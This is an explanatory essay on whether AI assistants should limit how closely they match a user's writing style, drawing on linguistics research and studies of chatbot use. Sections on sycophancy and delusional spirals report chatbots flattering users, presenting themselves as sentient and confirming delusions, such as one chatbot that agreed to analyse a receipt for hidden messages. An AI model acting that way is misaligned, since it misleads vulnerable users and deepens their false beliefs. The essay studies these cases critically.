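# Should AI assistants limit how closely they match a user's way of writing?

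## What linguistic convergence is and what a limit on it would mean

Linguistic convergence happens when a speaker's language becomes more like that of the person they are talking to. People pick up each other's words, sentence patterns, length and tone, mostly without noticing. AI assistants such as ChatGPT do something similar. They run on large language models, programs that write by predicting what text comes next, and their replies drift towards the user's style. It is an open question whether the companies that build them should limit this drift. Some people favour a limit, arguing that a familiar style can lead users to trust advice more than they should. Others would let assistants match users freely, because replies in a user's own register may be easier to follow. A middle position is to give the assistant a steady style that only the user can change.

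Suppose a user types "hey can i take ibuprofen w my blood pressure pills or nah". An assistant could give the same advice in three styles. If it converges, it might answer "nah not yet, it can push ur blood pressure up n make some of the pills work less well. ask a pharmacist first". If it writes the same way to everybody, which is called maintenance, it might answer "Not yet. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of the pills for it work less well. Ask a pharmacist first." If it diverges, or moves away from the user's style, it might answer "It would be advisable to refrain for the present. Ibuprofen may elevate blood pressure and diminish the efficacy of certain antihypertensive agents; kindly consult a pharmacist beforehand."

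A reader can't tell from the middle reply alone that the assistant was maintaining its style, without knowing how it writes to other people. If the user had written in tidy full sentences, the same reply would have looked like a match.

### Why people converge

The older of the two main explanations is communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop about fifty years ago. It holds that people adjust their speech to manage a relationship. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) traces convergence to an often unconscious need for approval or belonging. In work by Natale that it reviews, speakers with a stronger need for social approval moved further towards their partner's loudness and pause length. Power also affects convergence. In role-play at a bilingual workplace in Quebec, foremen converged more to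 managers than to workers. Giles and colleagues grant that approval does not explain every case, since some people learn tourists' languages because their living depends on it.

The same theory also covers speakers who move away from each other's style. In a 1977 experiment by Bourhis and Giles, a very English-sounding speaker asked people learning Welsh why they bothered with a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners broadened their Welsh accents in reply, and some added Welsh words. One woman, after a silence, quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. Speakers may also deliberately keep an accent or a language as a mark of who they are.

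Adjustment also helps people understand each other. *The "Dark Side" of CAT* (2016), a chapter in a volume that Giles edited, distinguishes this cognitive function from the affective function of managing the relationship. It also distinguishes what speakers do from what they intend. Someone who mimics an accent to mock it converges in language but intends to create distance. In this literature, over-accommodation is adjustment that the listener perceives as more than the situation needs, such as loud, simplified speech to a healthy older adult. Researchers who study language models often call convergence excessive when a model converges more than a person did at the same point in the same conversation, so a reply can be excessive by one definition but not the other.

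The second explanation, which has much less to do with relationships, is the interactive alignment model, proposed in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004). In this model, hearing a form makes the listener more likely to use it. Pickering and Garrod call this priming and take it to be automatic and nearly effortless. For example, Dutch speakers tended to answer "At five o'clock" when asked "At what time do you close?" and "Five o'clock" when asked "What time do you close?" In a picture-description task by Branigan and colleagues, one of the two speakers secretly followed a script. When that speaker described a cowboy "offering the robber the banana", the real participant tended to use the same construction for the next picture, and the effect was considerably stronger when both descriptions used the same verb.

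That last detail is central to the theory. Pickering and Garrod argue that similarity at one level increases similarity at the next, from words to grammar and eventually to the situation model, a person's mental picture of what the conversation is about. Their favourite evidence is a game in which two players in separate rooms describe positions in a maze. Some pairs came to describe shapes ("upside down T") and others paths and counts, but both members of a pair settled on the same scheme, usually without discussing it. Sharing a scheme saves work because neither player has to keep track of two pictures of the maze.

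Critics replied at once that this leaves out the partner. Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, objected that the model ignores how flexibly people adjust to a particular person, and *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004) argued for processes that are less automatic but not fully deliberate. Later findings have strengthened the objection. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review experiments in which speakers reused the expressions of children and non-native adults more than those of native adults, and reused a computer's words more when a start-up screen presented it as a basic system. Priming alone doesn't explain the difference, since the word is the same whoever produces it. Wu and Cai propose that speakers keep a model of their partner and make more effort when they expect trouble being understood.

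Pickering and Garrod allowed for deliberate modelling of the other person as a fallback that takes more effort and is used when priming fails, so the dispute is about how often people need it. Priming seems to best explain convergence in grammar, which speakers rarely monitor, while accommodation theory seems to best explain convergence in accent and choice of language, where identity is at stake. The cause matters because matching is some evidence of goodwill when goodwill motivates it, but is evidence of very little when a person repeats a word only because they have just heard it.

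### The levels at which language can converge

A reply can match a message at some levels but not others. The ibuprofen question gives an example of each main level.

| Level | What a converging reply would do |
|---|---|
| Function words (short grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and negations) | Use "my", "your" and the like about as often as the user does |
| Content words | Write "blood pressure pills", where a doctor might write "antihypertensives" |
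| Grammar | Answer in loose fragments |
| Length | Keep to a line or two |
| Emotional tone | Stay offhand, or sound worried if the user does |
| Dialect and spelling | Write "nah" and "ur" |

Readers notice the features in the bottom rows first, but much of the research counts function words, because people use them mostly without thinking and they appear in writing on any topic.

Speakers can converge on one level while diverging on another. Giles and colleagues describe a study of mixed-sex conversations in which women converged to men in total number of words and in interruptions, but diverged in laughter. They also describe French Canadian shoppers in 1970s Montreal who asked, in fluent English, for a French-speaking assistant. Convergence can also be partial. Someone who speaks at 50 words a minute might speed up only to 75 when talking to a partner who speaks at 100.

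Matching goes wrong most easily with dialect, because speakers adjust towards how they believe the other person speaks. In experiments by Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire, people of unequal status who started out sounding alike moved apart, because each shifted towards the speech they expected from someone of the other's rank. An assistant that guesses a user's dialect from a few typed clues runs a similar risk, and the user may also take the attempt for mockery.

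### What convergence is not

Two people who both write terse emails will write alike even if neither has adapted to the other. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, therefore uses "convergence" for movement towards a partner and "alignment" for the similarity that results. "Convergence" is the safer term because Pickering and Garrod use "alignment" for shared mental representations, and the word has a third meaning in AI safety. One way to separate convergence from existing similarity is to compare a reply with both the message it answers and an unrelated message from another conversation. Similarity to the unrelated message shows how much overlap there would be anyway. Any extra similarity to the message it answers is still not purely convergence, as Eberstadt points out, because a message and its answer share a topic.

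A friendly tone is also different from matching. When a user is curt, an assistant that greets everyone warmly sounds less like that user. An experiment that compares a warm chatbot with a cold one tests warmth, and may also test matching, but only if the chatbot's manner depends on how each participant writes.

People most often confuse convergence with sycophancy, which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes as a tendency to align with the user's preferences and expectations even at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy concerns what an assistant tells the user, while convergence concerns how the assistant says it. The slangy ibuprofen reply matched the user's style and still told them to wait. An assistant could also be sycophantic without converging, for example by approving a casual writer's dangerous plan in formal prose.

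Matching a user's style can be hard to separate from endorsing what they say. An elated reply to a user who is elated about a business idea conveys a judgement of the idea, even if no sentence states one. Restating the user's message is also hard to classify. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of conversations in which users developed delusional beliefs, counts reflective summaries as sycophantic and found them in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Such summaries reuse the user's words, so they would also score highly on a measure of word matching. The chatbots often went on to exaggerate what they had restated, and in 37.5% of messages they ascribed grand significance to the user. The logs cannot show what effect the repeated wording had apart from the flattery.

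### How a language model comes to converge

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) suggests that a language model's convergence comes from pretraining. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. Many of the documents have a single author and tend to keep one style throughout, so a continuation in the same style is usually the better guess, whether the text is a chat in lower-case slang or a contract. This explanation does not require the model to have a relationship to manage or a wish to be liked. It is still a hypothesis, because the study measured how closely replies resembled the conversation before them and did not test the cause.

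A pretrained model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, which is the core of instruction tuning, and usually on human preferences as well. They commonly do the preference training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgments, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. The effect on style depends on what the raters like. Matching should increase if they prefer answers in their own register and decrease if they prefer polished paragraphs. The measured effect differs by feature. Blevins and colleagues found that tuned models mostly matched less but repeated names more, while Eberstadt found more overlap in grammar, at least before adjusting for how much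 structure each reply contained.

Companies also shape style after training through the system prompt, a set of instructions they place ahead of every conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it praised almost anything users wrote. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, compared the system prompts from before and after the first fix, using text that an outsider had extracted from the model. The earlier prompt contained instructions to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the course of the conversation, and to "try to match the user's vibe".

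This is some evidence, but not proof, that an instruction to match produces flattery. OpenAI had not confirmed that deleting the line was part of the fix, and Willison said he chose to believe it was because OpenAI had not denied it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports OpenAI's own explanation, which was that training had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" signals. The instruction, the training, or both could have caused the flattery.

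Saved memory is another influence because it adds notes from earlier conversations to the text that the model continues, giving the model more of the user's habits and preferences to fit. In its account of the same episode, quoted by Willison, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. That account covers flattery, not whether memory also increases stylistic matching.

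### Four kinds of limit

"Limit" could mean at least four different policies, and an argument for one may be no argument for the rest.

The simplest is a house style, where the company chooses one way of writing and the assistant uses it with everybody, as in the plain ibuprofen reply. Users will not always find this neutral. When a French speaker asks a question in French and gets an answer in English, the person answering is practicing maintenance, and the French speaker will probably think they made too little effort. A house style can still allow some flexibility. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, draw on a distinction between personalization, where a system adapts to users without their knowledge, and customization, where users choose the settings themselves. A company could rule out the first and offer the second. However, research they cite suggests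 that people with high digital literacy prefer customization and people with low digital literacy prefer personalization, so the users who most need the settings may find them least appealing.

A narrower limit would cap only certain features. The assistant might freely match the user's language, vocabulary and preferred length but not copy their slang, dialect spellings or emotional pitch. This would aim to keep the matching that helps people understand and drop the matching that mainly builds rapport. Some features do both, however. For example, using the user's word for their pills makes the advice clearer and also makes the assistant sound like a member of the user's group.

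Deliberate divergence goes further than restraint. The assistant would become more formal as the user became more casual, or calmer as the user became more excited. Becoming calmer has more to recommend it. The pompous ibuprofen reply shows what can go wrong with becoming more formal, because "antihypertensive agents" is harder to understand and the reply sounds disdainful. Giles and colleagues give a human example, in which a young man says "mate" and invites an elder for 3:30, and the elder accepts for 15:30 and calls him "young man".

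Finally, the assistant could match the user's style until something suggested danger, such as the user writing that the chatbot had revealed a secret mission to them, and then switch to a steadier or more distant style. Most people would never notice this policy. But it requires detecting risk, and any detector will miss some people in trouble and flag others who are drafting a novel. The style would also change mid-conversation, possibly when the user is least able to make sense of it.

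All four policies govern style alone. An assistant with an immovable house style can still tell someone that a terrible plan is brilliant.

### Who counts as a vulnerable user

A vulnerable user is someone whose condition or situation makes misplaced trust more likely or more harmful. The usual examples are a person with delusions, a child, or an isolated person who talks to little besides the assistant. The higher likelihood and the greater harm don't always go together. A lonely person may trust too readily, while someone taking blood pressure pills may be as sceptical as anyone but have more to lose from a wrong answer.

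A diagnosis is a poor way to define who is vulnerable. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) starts from almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which long exchanges with chatbots left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. It then uses a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes to show that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even this user. Forcing the chatbot to be factual reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The model concerns sycophancy, so it is not direct evidence about writing style, but it suggests that conversations with a sycophantic chatbot can make someone vulnerable who was not vulnerable before.

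Visible categories such as age are also poor guides to how a person wants to be spoken to. Giles and colleagues recount research on nurses who used baby talk with groups of older people in institutions, regardless of each person's abilities. Residents who could look after themselves found it demeaning and irritating, while others with far lower abilities found it nurturing. The nurses could see the people they were talking to, whereas an AI assistant usually has only the text.

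## The case for a limit

The case for limiting convergence is that users may believe advice more readily when it is written in their own style, even though style has no bearing on whether the advice is right. Writing "ur" to match a user, for example, doesn't make advice about ibuprofen more accurate. The strongest version of the argument has five premises.

1. When an assistant matches a user's style, the user trusts it more. (Empirical. Researchers have tested this between people and with machines.)
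2. Accuracy does not earn the extra trust, since an assistant can match perfectly and still be wrong. (Mostly a point of logic.)
3. People who trust a source more check it less. (Empirical. A fair test has to count errors caught or sources opened, because people can report more trust and go on checking.)
4. Assistants match more closely than people do, and they do it with hundreds of millions of users. (The comparison is empirical, and the answer differs by feature. Nobody disputes the scale.)
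5. Some of those users are badly placed to notice. (Empirical but hard to test, because nobody can ethically induce delusions to see what makes them worse.)

The argument concludes that companies should limit how closely assistants match a user's way of writing. To reach that conclusion, it also needs the premise that a limit would prevent more harm than it caused. Someone could accept the five premises above and still reject the conclusion because they think replies in a user's own style help too many people to limit them.

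Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an assistant answers a million questions about medicines and gets 5% of them wrong. If users check 40% of the answers, 30,000 wrong ones go unchecked. If matching users' writing makes them check only 30%, 35,000 go unchecked, even though the assistant is just as accurate. A change too small for any one user to notice could matter at this scale. But if users trust the assistant more and still check just as often, the number stays at 30,000 and the argument is much weaker. Some people would also be better off trusting the assistant more, such as those who spend an hour confirming correct answers or who ignore good advice.

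Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people's trust in chatbots is already poorly calibrated. Factory operators learn a machine's limits through training and by watching it perform, whereas chatbot users go largely by how the conversation feels. Gulati and Oliver compare the chatbot to a skilled salesperson, who adapts to each customer while working for someone else. They draw on earlier research and add no new data, and their argument covers much more than matching. They think trust comes from fluent language, a human-like presence, quick and consistent responses, and ease of use, all of which an assistant could have even if it wrote to everyone in the same style.

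### Matching costs a machine nothing

When a listener picks up a speaker's phrasing, it is modest evidence that the listener is engaged, because noticing the phrasing takes some of a person's limited attention. It may also suggest that the two belong to the same group, since outsiders often don't know the words.

Repeating a speaker's phrase is evidence of attention only if attentive listeners do it more often than distracted ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attentive listeners repeat a phrase in 60% of conversations and distracted ones in 20%. Hearing the phrase repeated then triples the odds that the listener was paying attention. An assistant repeats phrases at about the same rate whether or not its advice is sound, and whether or not its maker cares about the user's interests, so the repetition leaves the odds of either roughly unchanged. A user who reacts as they would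 to a person is drawing a conclusion that the repetition doesn't support.

This argument is stronger for attention than for shared outlook, because automatic repetition was never much evidence of goodwill, even between friends. Users might also learn to ignore the matching, just as people don't read "Dear" in a letter from the tax office as affection, but they would have to notice it first.

*Speaking to No One* (2026), a theoretical account of delusions involving chatbots, suggests that users who don't discount a chatbot's coherent language may come to treat it as evidence of a shared inner life. The conversation then "begins to function as a source of validation", whatever its content. On this account, a user could be deluded about what they are talking to without having strange beliefs about anything else.

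The conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, fit this description but also suggest a simpler explanation. All 19 users in the study treated the chatbot as sentient, but the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, with lines such as "This is emergence." A user who reads that hardly needs subtle cues from style to mistake a chatbot for a mind. A company worried about this mistake would do better to stop the explicit claims first.

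### A borrowed word can concede the point

Matching a user's content words raises a different problem when those words contain a false belief. In conversation, a speaker who labels something in effect proposes a way to see it, and a partner who reuses the label usually accepts the proposal, as the players in Pickering and Garrod's maze game did.

Suppose a user writes, "The Watchers moved my keys again. Should I change the locks?" An assistant that matches the user's wording might answer, "If the Watchers have a key, new locks would help." The advice is reasonable, but the answer takes the Watchers' existence for granted. Linguists call this a presupposition, and it remains even when the sentence is negated, so "The Watchers probably didn't move your keys" disagrees with the user but still treats the Watchers as real. The assistant could give the same advice without using the name by saying,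 "If you think someone has a key, new locks would help."

Lawyers have long known that they can concede part of an argument by using an opponent's word. The sociologist Brenda Danet studied a 1975 Boston trial in which a doctor was charged with manslaughter after performing an abortion. The prosecution spoke of a "baby" and the defence of a "fetus". Manslaughter requires the death of a person, so either side would have conceded much of its case by using the other's word. Such words also seem to affect people outside court. The psychology magazine In-Mind describes studies in which participants saw a fetus as lacking human traits compared with a child.

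Those studies concern attitudes to a familiar pair of words, and they don't show that hearing a chatbot say "the Watchers" strengthens a delusion. The argument that using a name can presuppose a disputed claim still holds, and of all the arguments for a limit, it depends least on experiments about trust. But it supports only a narrow limit. An assistant concedes nothing by writing "blood pressure pills", and it could copy a user's spelling, length and tone while declining to use one loaded name.

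Declining to use a user's terms has drawbacks too. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, cite research on how clinicians respond to delusions in a crisis. The clinicians mostly draw out the belief and try to understand its effects, and less often question whether it is true. It is hard to ask someone about the Watchers while avoiding the word. Saying "the people you call the Watchers" lets an assistant use the name without endorsing it, but a frightened person may hear the phrase as disbelief.

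### Convergence as deference

People tend to echo other people's language more when they have little power, and when the person they are answering has a lot. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) found both patterns among Wikipedia editors discussing changes and in oral arguments at the US Supreme Court. It measured how readily each person's reply echoed the function words of the message it answered, using more than 240,000 exchanges from Wikipedia and 50,389 from the Court.

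Personality could produce part of this pattern, since sociable people might both echo others more and rise faster. The researchers could check this on Wikipedia, where editors become administrators through a public election with a recorded date, by comparing the same person before and after promotion. The new administrators' echoing changed suddenly, as did the echoing of people who wrote to them, which is hard to attribute to a stable personality.

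Power came from dependence as well as rank. People also converged more when they were trying to convince somebody who held the opposing view, because they temporarily depended on that person. Their position is uncomfortably similar to that of Gulati and Oliver's salesperson.

An assistant that always matches therefore behaves, in this one respect, like a subordinate or a petitioner, and users may come to see it as one. A person surrounded by deferential staff may stop expecting to be corrected and may mistake politeness for agreement. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues did not test whether matching affects users this way. They used a computer to infer power from language, and they remark that people do not notice the effects when reading or listening. If constant matching makes users feel senior, they won't be able to tell why.

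There are two reasons to doubt the inference. First, a competing theory, which the same researchers mention, predicts that high-status speakers will converge more because they want their listeners to understand them. An assistant that explains a drug interaction in the patient's own words looks more like a good doctor than a nervous employee. Second, deference is hard to reconcile with the first premise of the main argument, because people often discount advice from someone who seems eager to please. An assistant that sounded deferential might therefore lose authority and prompt more checking. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is stronger.

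### The amplification spiral

The most developed theory linking convergence to serious harm comes from Augustin and colleagues, who reviewed the literature on delusions that people develop while using chatbots. They use "delusions" to mean persistent false beliefs that the user and the chatbot build together over many exchanges. They propose that three features of chatbots combine to produce an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have experienced one.

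The first feature is linguistic alignment, their name for convergence in words and grammar. The second is hyperpersonalised generation, in which the chatbot produces new material from the user's ideas and history. A chatbot can keep elaborating indefinitely, whereas a friend would eventually get tired or irritated. The third is sycophancy.

Suppose a user half-suspects that their neighbours are sending them coded messages. They describe this in their own vocabulary, and the chatbot replies in the same terms. It also adds something new, perhaps a link between the code and a date the user mentioned last week, and praises the user for noticing. The user's next message starts from this larger theory. Each round gives the chatbot more personal material and the user more apparent confirmation, but neither tests the theory against anything outside the conversation. Matching the user's writing contributes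 to this by making the exchange easier and probably by raising the user's trust.

Augustin and colleagues also write that people with psychosis tend to reach conclusions on little evidence and to see intentions where there are none, so a chatbot may act as an "amplifier" of their existing illness. In people with no history of psychosis, it may act as a "catalyst", and the process may be better compared to how people drift into conspiracy theories or cults.

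The evidence from individual cases comes mostly from press reports. One man with no previous mental illness spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot. Another asked ChatGPT to search a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages. It answered, "I agree 100%: this needs a full forensic-textual glyph analysis", and reported finding references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. The quoted reply is sycophantic, but the list of people and agencies is a better example of hyperpersonalised text, because it could have come only from this user's history and fears.

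The example of convergence is much weaker. A man who believed that Google's Gemini was his romantic partner panicked when he thought he had lost contact with it. The chatbot, which usually wrote at length, replied in short sentences, beginning with "You have reached me. I am right here." The reply matched the length and urgency of his message, but a sensible person would also write briefly to someone in a panic. The possible harm came from the assurance that his partner was there, which a long, formal reply could also have given him.

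Clinical reports give more detail about the patients but do not isolate the chatbot's role. Augustin and colleagues cite the first published case of new psychosis associated with a chatbot, in which the patient relapsed after using the chatbot again but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication. The title of another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, includes a competing cause, substance use.

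Everything beyond these observations is theory. Separate studies support the claims that chatbots converge, personalise and flatter, but nobody has shown that the three combine into a spiral, or that closer matching makes delusions more likely. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They also suspect that sycophancy is the most harmful of the three. If they are right, an assistant with a plain, unvarying style could still sustain most of the spiral through sycophancy.

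The three features are also hard to separate in practice. When a chatbot rephrases and extends what a user has written, Augustin and colleagues count this both as possible support for linguistic alignment and as an element of hyperpersonalisation. Moore and colleagues had coded reflective summaries as sycophancy. Testing the theory would require varying the chatbot's style while holding its claims and praise constant.

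### What the chat logs measured

None of the 28 codes that Moore and colleagues used for their chat logs measures similarity of style, so their results can't directly show whether matching a user's style is harmful. Their closest result is that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times likelier than usual to do the same within its next few messages. After such a message from either side, the conversation also tended to continue for more than twice as long. The chatbot took up the user's emotional register, which is a kind of convergence, but "I love you too" is a statement as well as a tone. The conversations may also have lasted longer simply because people who are already attached talk for longer.

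In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) measured mirroring more directly in logs from the same 19 people. Their "belief mirroring" concerns content and occurs when a user's message endorsing a delusion makes the chatbot more likely to endorse one. They compared it with three other paths of influence, using a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, an effect that fades over time.

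| Path of influence | Strength of the initial push | Turns until half of it fades | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot (belief mirroring) | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, where each extra unit multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. Effects that occur close together add up. Mirroring had by far the strongest effect at first, but it faded so fast that the chatbot's influence on the user overtook it after about two turns. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect. For roughly a quarter of its messages, they raised the odds of another delusional message at least sevenfold.

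This result weakens the idea that harm comes mainly from a chatbot copying its user. In these logs, the user often started something and the chatbot then kept it going, so an assistant that stopped copying its user could still copy itself. We would expect this under the pretraining hypothesis of Blevins and colleagues, because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it continues.

Mehta and colleagues also found that a version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fit the logs significantly worse. This helps the case for a limit because it is some evidence that these people would not have written the same things to any listener. But the method only shows that one side's messages help to predict the other's, which does not prove cause. The users had also come forward because they felt harmed, and the language model that labelled the messages made mistakes. Most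 human raters disagreed with about a third of the "delusional" labels it gave to user messages.

Simulation avoids the ethical problem of experimenting on people at risk. Dohnány and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, had chatbots talk to simulated users who began by wondering whether colleagues had left them out of lunch on purpose. A separate model rated each message for paranoia. In the example they give, paranoia grew, but the chatbot was both flattering the user and adapting to the context, so the growth can't be attributed to either. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tracks delusion-related language across 3,500 simulated conversations of 34 turns each, with simulated users based on real people's social media posts. The same approach could pair one simulated user with two chatbots that made identical claims in different styles, though a simulated user might not respond to style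 as a person would.

### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI released the latest published figures in October 2025. As the technology newsletter Platformer reported, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, 0.15% expressed suicidal intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the numbers at about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The groups could overlap, so adding the totals could count some people more than once.

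OpenAI counted people who showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been ill anyway, and some may have found the conversation useful. Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. According to a summary by Augustin and colleagues, severe distortion of reality, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though it was more common when people discussed their personal lives and relationships.

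If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a limit that applied to everybody would change the assistant's manner for about 1,400 people for each one who showed those signs. The limit could still be worthwhile if it did the others almost no harm. But if it made medical advice harder for them to follow, the extra misunderstandings might do more harm than the limit prevented. The weekly count also leaves out vulnerable users who show no sign of a crisis.

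## The case for matching the user

One argument for matching a user's style is that a limit might cause misunderstandings. Style affects whether a reader understands advice, and someone who misreads good advice about blood pressure pills can be harmed as much as someone who trusts bad advice. People adjust their words to each other in ordinary conversation, largely because it works. On this view, anyone who wants assistants to stop should have to show what users would gain.

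### Agreeing on what to call things

People seldom choose the same word for the same thing. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) found that in each of five areas where people might use a computer, two people spontaneously favoured the same term for an object less than 20% of the time. This was a serious problem when computers obeyed only exact commands, because one person would type "remove" to get rid of a file while others tried "erase", "kill" or "trash". Accepting synonyms created another problem, because people also used one word for different things. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that in an application with only 25 commands, two people who chose the same term had a 15% chance of meaning the same command.

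People solve the problem between themselves by settling on words as they talk. Brennan and the psychologist Herbert Clark called the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two partners about how to think of something, which they mark by using the same name for it. In their experiments, published in 1996, pairs of people who couldn't see each other had to put identical sets of picture cards in the same order. At first each set had only one fish, so "the fish" was enough. Then the experimenters added more fish, and the pairs needed longer names, such as "the rainbow fish". When the experimenters removed the extra fish, "the fish" would have been enough again, but people still used the longer name about half the time. They were more likely to go back to the short name with a new partner, which suggests they hadn't kept the long one only out of habit.

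Breaking a pact slows the listener down. In the experiment reported in *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), each participant and a partner working for the researchers first agreed on names for objects, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the partner or a newcomer called the same object "the silver pipe". Participants were slower to look at the object when their partner used the new name, but not when the newcomer did. Listeners seem to assume that a partner who changes the word means something different.

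A user who asks about "blood pressure pills" and gets an answer about "antihypertensives" may wonder in the same way whether the answer covers the pills in their cupboard. The experiment timed glances at objects, not decisions about medicine, so it can't show how often this confusion would do harm.

It is also unclear whether language models form pacts at all. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared real pairs of AI models, which played repeated rounds of a similar naming game together, with artificial pairs made by combining agents that had not played together. Wording overlapped almost completely in both. Among humans, real partners' wording overlapped more than that of artificial pairs, and the difference grew as the game went on. The AI models may simply have started with the same vocabulary. An assistant that repeats a user's word could therefore drop it later, after the user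 has come to rely on it.

### Does a matching chatbot make a task easier?

In *Talk to Me on My Level*, Spillner and Wenig (2021) tested this with Konrad, a chatbot that answered questions about films at an imaginary cinema. Konrad was much simpler than today's assistants. It filled in fixed templates, so the researchers could change its wording without changing the information. One version always used its own terms. Another used the user's terms, such as "story" instead of "plot" if the user had asked about the story. A third built its answers from the user's sentences, so it also copied their structure.

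The 75 participants, 25 per version, used Konrad to find a film they wanted to see and rated the experience on 100-point scales. Lower scores are better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the version that used its own terms.

| | Konrad's own terms | User's terms | User's terms and sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 45.6 | 37.0 | 34.4* |
| Effort | 55.8 | 39.2* | 41.6 |
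| Frustration | 54.6 | 36.2* | 38.2 |

Participants did not find the matching versions noticeably friendlier, more natural or better informed. If this result holds up, matching can make a task feel easier without making the chatbot more likeable, which somewhat weakens the case for a limit. But the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference in liking. Spillner and Wenig measured how hard the task felt, but not how well people understood the answers.

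Newer work with language models has not yet cleanly repeated this test. *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (Schaaij, Boumans and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-planning study in which Srivastava and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to use as many of the user's words and idioms as possible, or as few. The replies differed as intended, which shows that a model can match users on request but not that matching helps them plan better trips. In *Vibe Check* (2025), users reacted better to language-model agents whose personality was close to their own, and one very extraverted user called a reserved agent "very robotic". But that study matched personality, and an agent can share a user's enthusiasm without using any of their words. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) tested a chatbot that adapted its style to each user's last five messages,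 but the chatbot was a companion rather than a tool for completing tasks.

### Readers who know fewer words

Matching should help most when the reader has a small vocabulary. The words a person has just used are the only ones an assistant can be fairly sure they know. A fluent adult can usually guess what an unfamiliar word means from the rest of the sentence, but a child, a second-language speaker or someone who reads with difficulty may not be able to.

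People already seem to adjust how closely they match a partner. Schaaij and colleagues review a picture-matching game by Ivanova and colleagues in which native speakers matched non-native partners more closely, especially when they could not be sure of being understood. Most users in Konrad's trial were native German speakers writing in English, so its results may apply more to second-language users than to everyone else.

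Copying each message can cause problems for these same users. Konrad recognised "cards" as one person's word for "tickets", an easy mistake for a German speaker. Repeating "cards" would keep the conversation moving but leave a learner thinking that the word was right. People with dementia often lose words or substitute the wrong ones, so Schaaij and colleagues, who are developing a spoken assistant for them, propose matching a person's usual vocabulary instead of their latest sentence. Using interviews with Dutch veterans, mostly in their eighties, they found that ten minutes of speech was enough to build a useful profile of about 50 words. The words a person favoured at the start of an interview kept recurring later. They tested whether the profile stayed accurate, but not whether hearing those words helps someone with dementia to understand.

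For people with limited literacy, the evidence is even thinner. A short, misspelled message may come from a weak reader or from a skilled one typing in a hurry. Even when the assistant knows the user's reading level, it may not be able to write at that level. Schaaij and colleagues cite work by Amin and colleagues in which language models could adjust somewhat to a requested school grade but had difficulty below sixth grade (about age eleven).

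### When the user writes in a dialect

Assistants already match some varieties of English more than others. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote the same requests in several varieties, including African American English (AAE), in which "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies" is grammatical. They then measured how much the replies changed with the variety. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they did not differ at all. Across five deployed chatbots, AAE scored at most 0.009, while British spelling scored between 0.089 and 0.207 and Nigerian Pidgin between 0.116 and 0.502.

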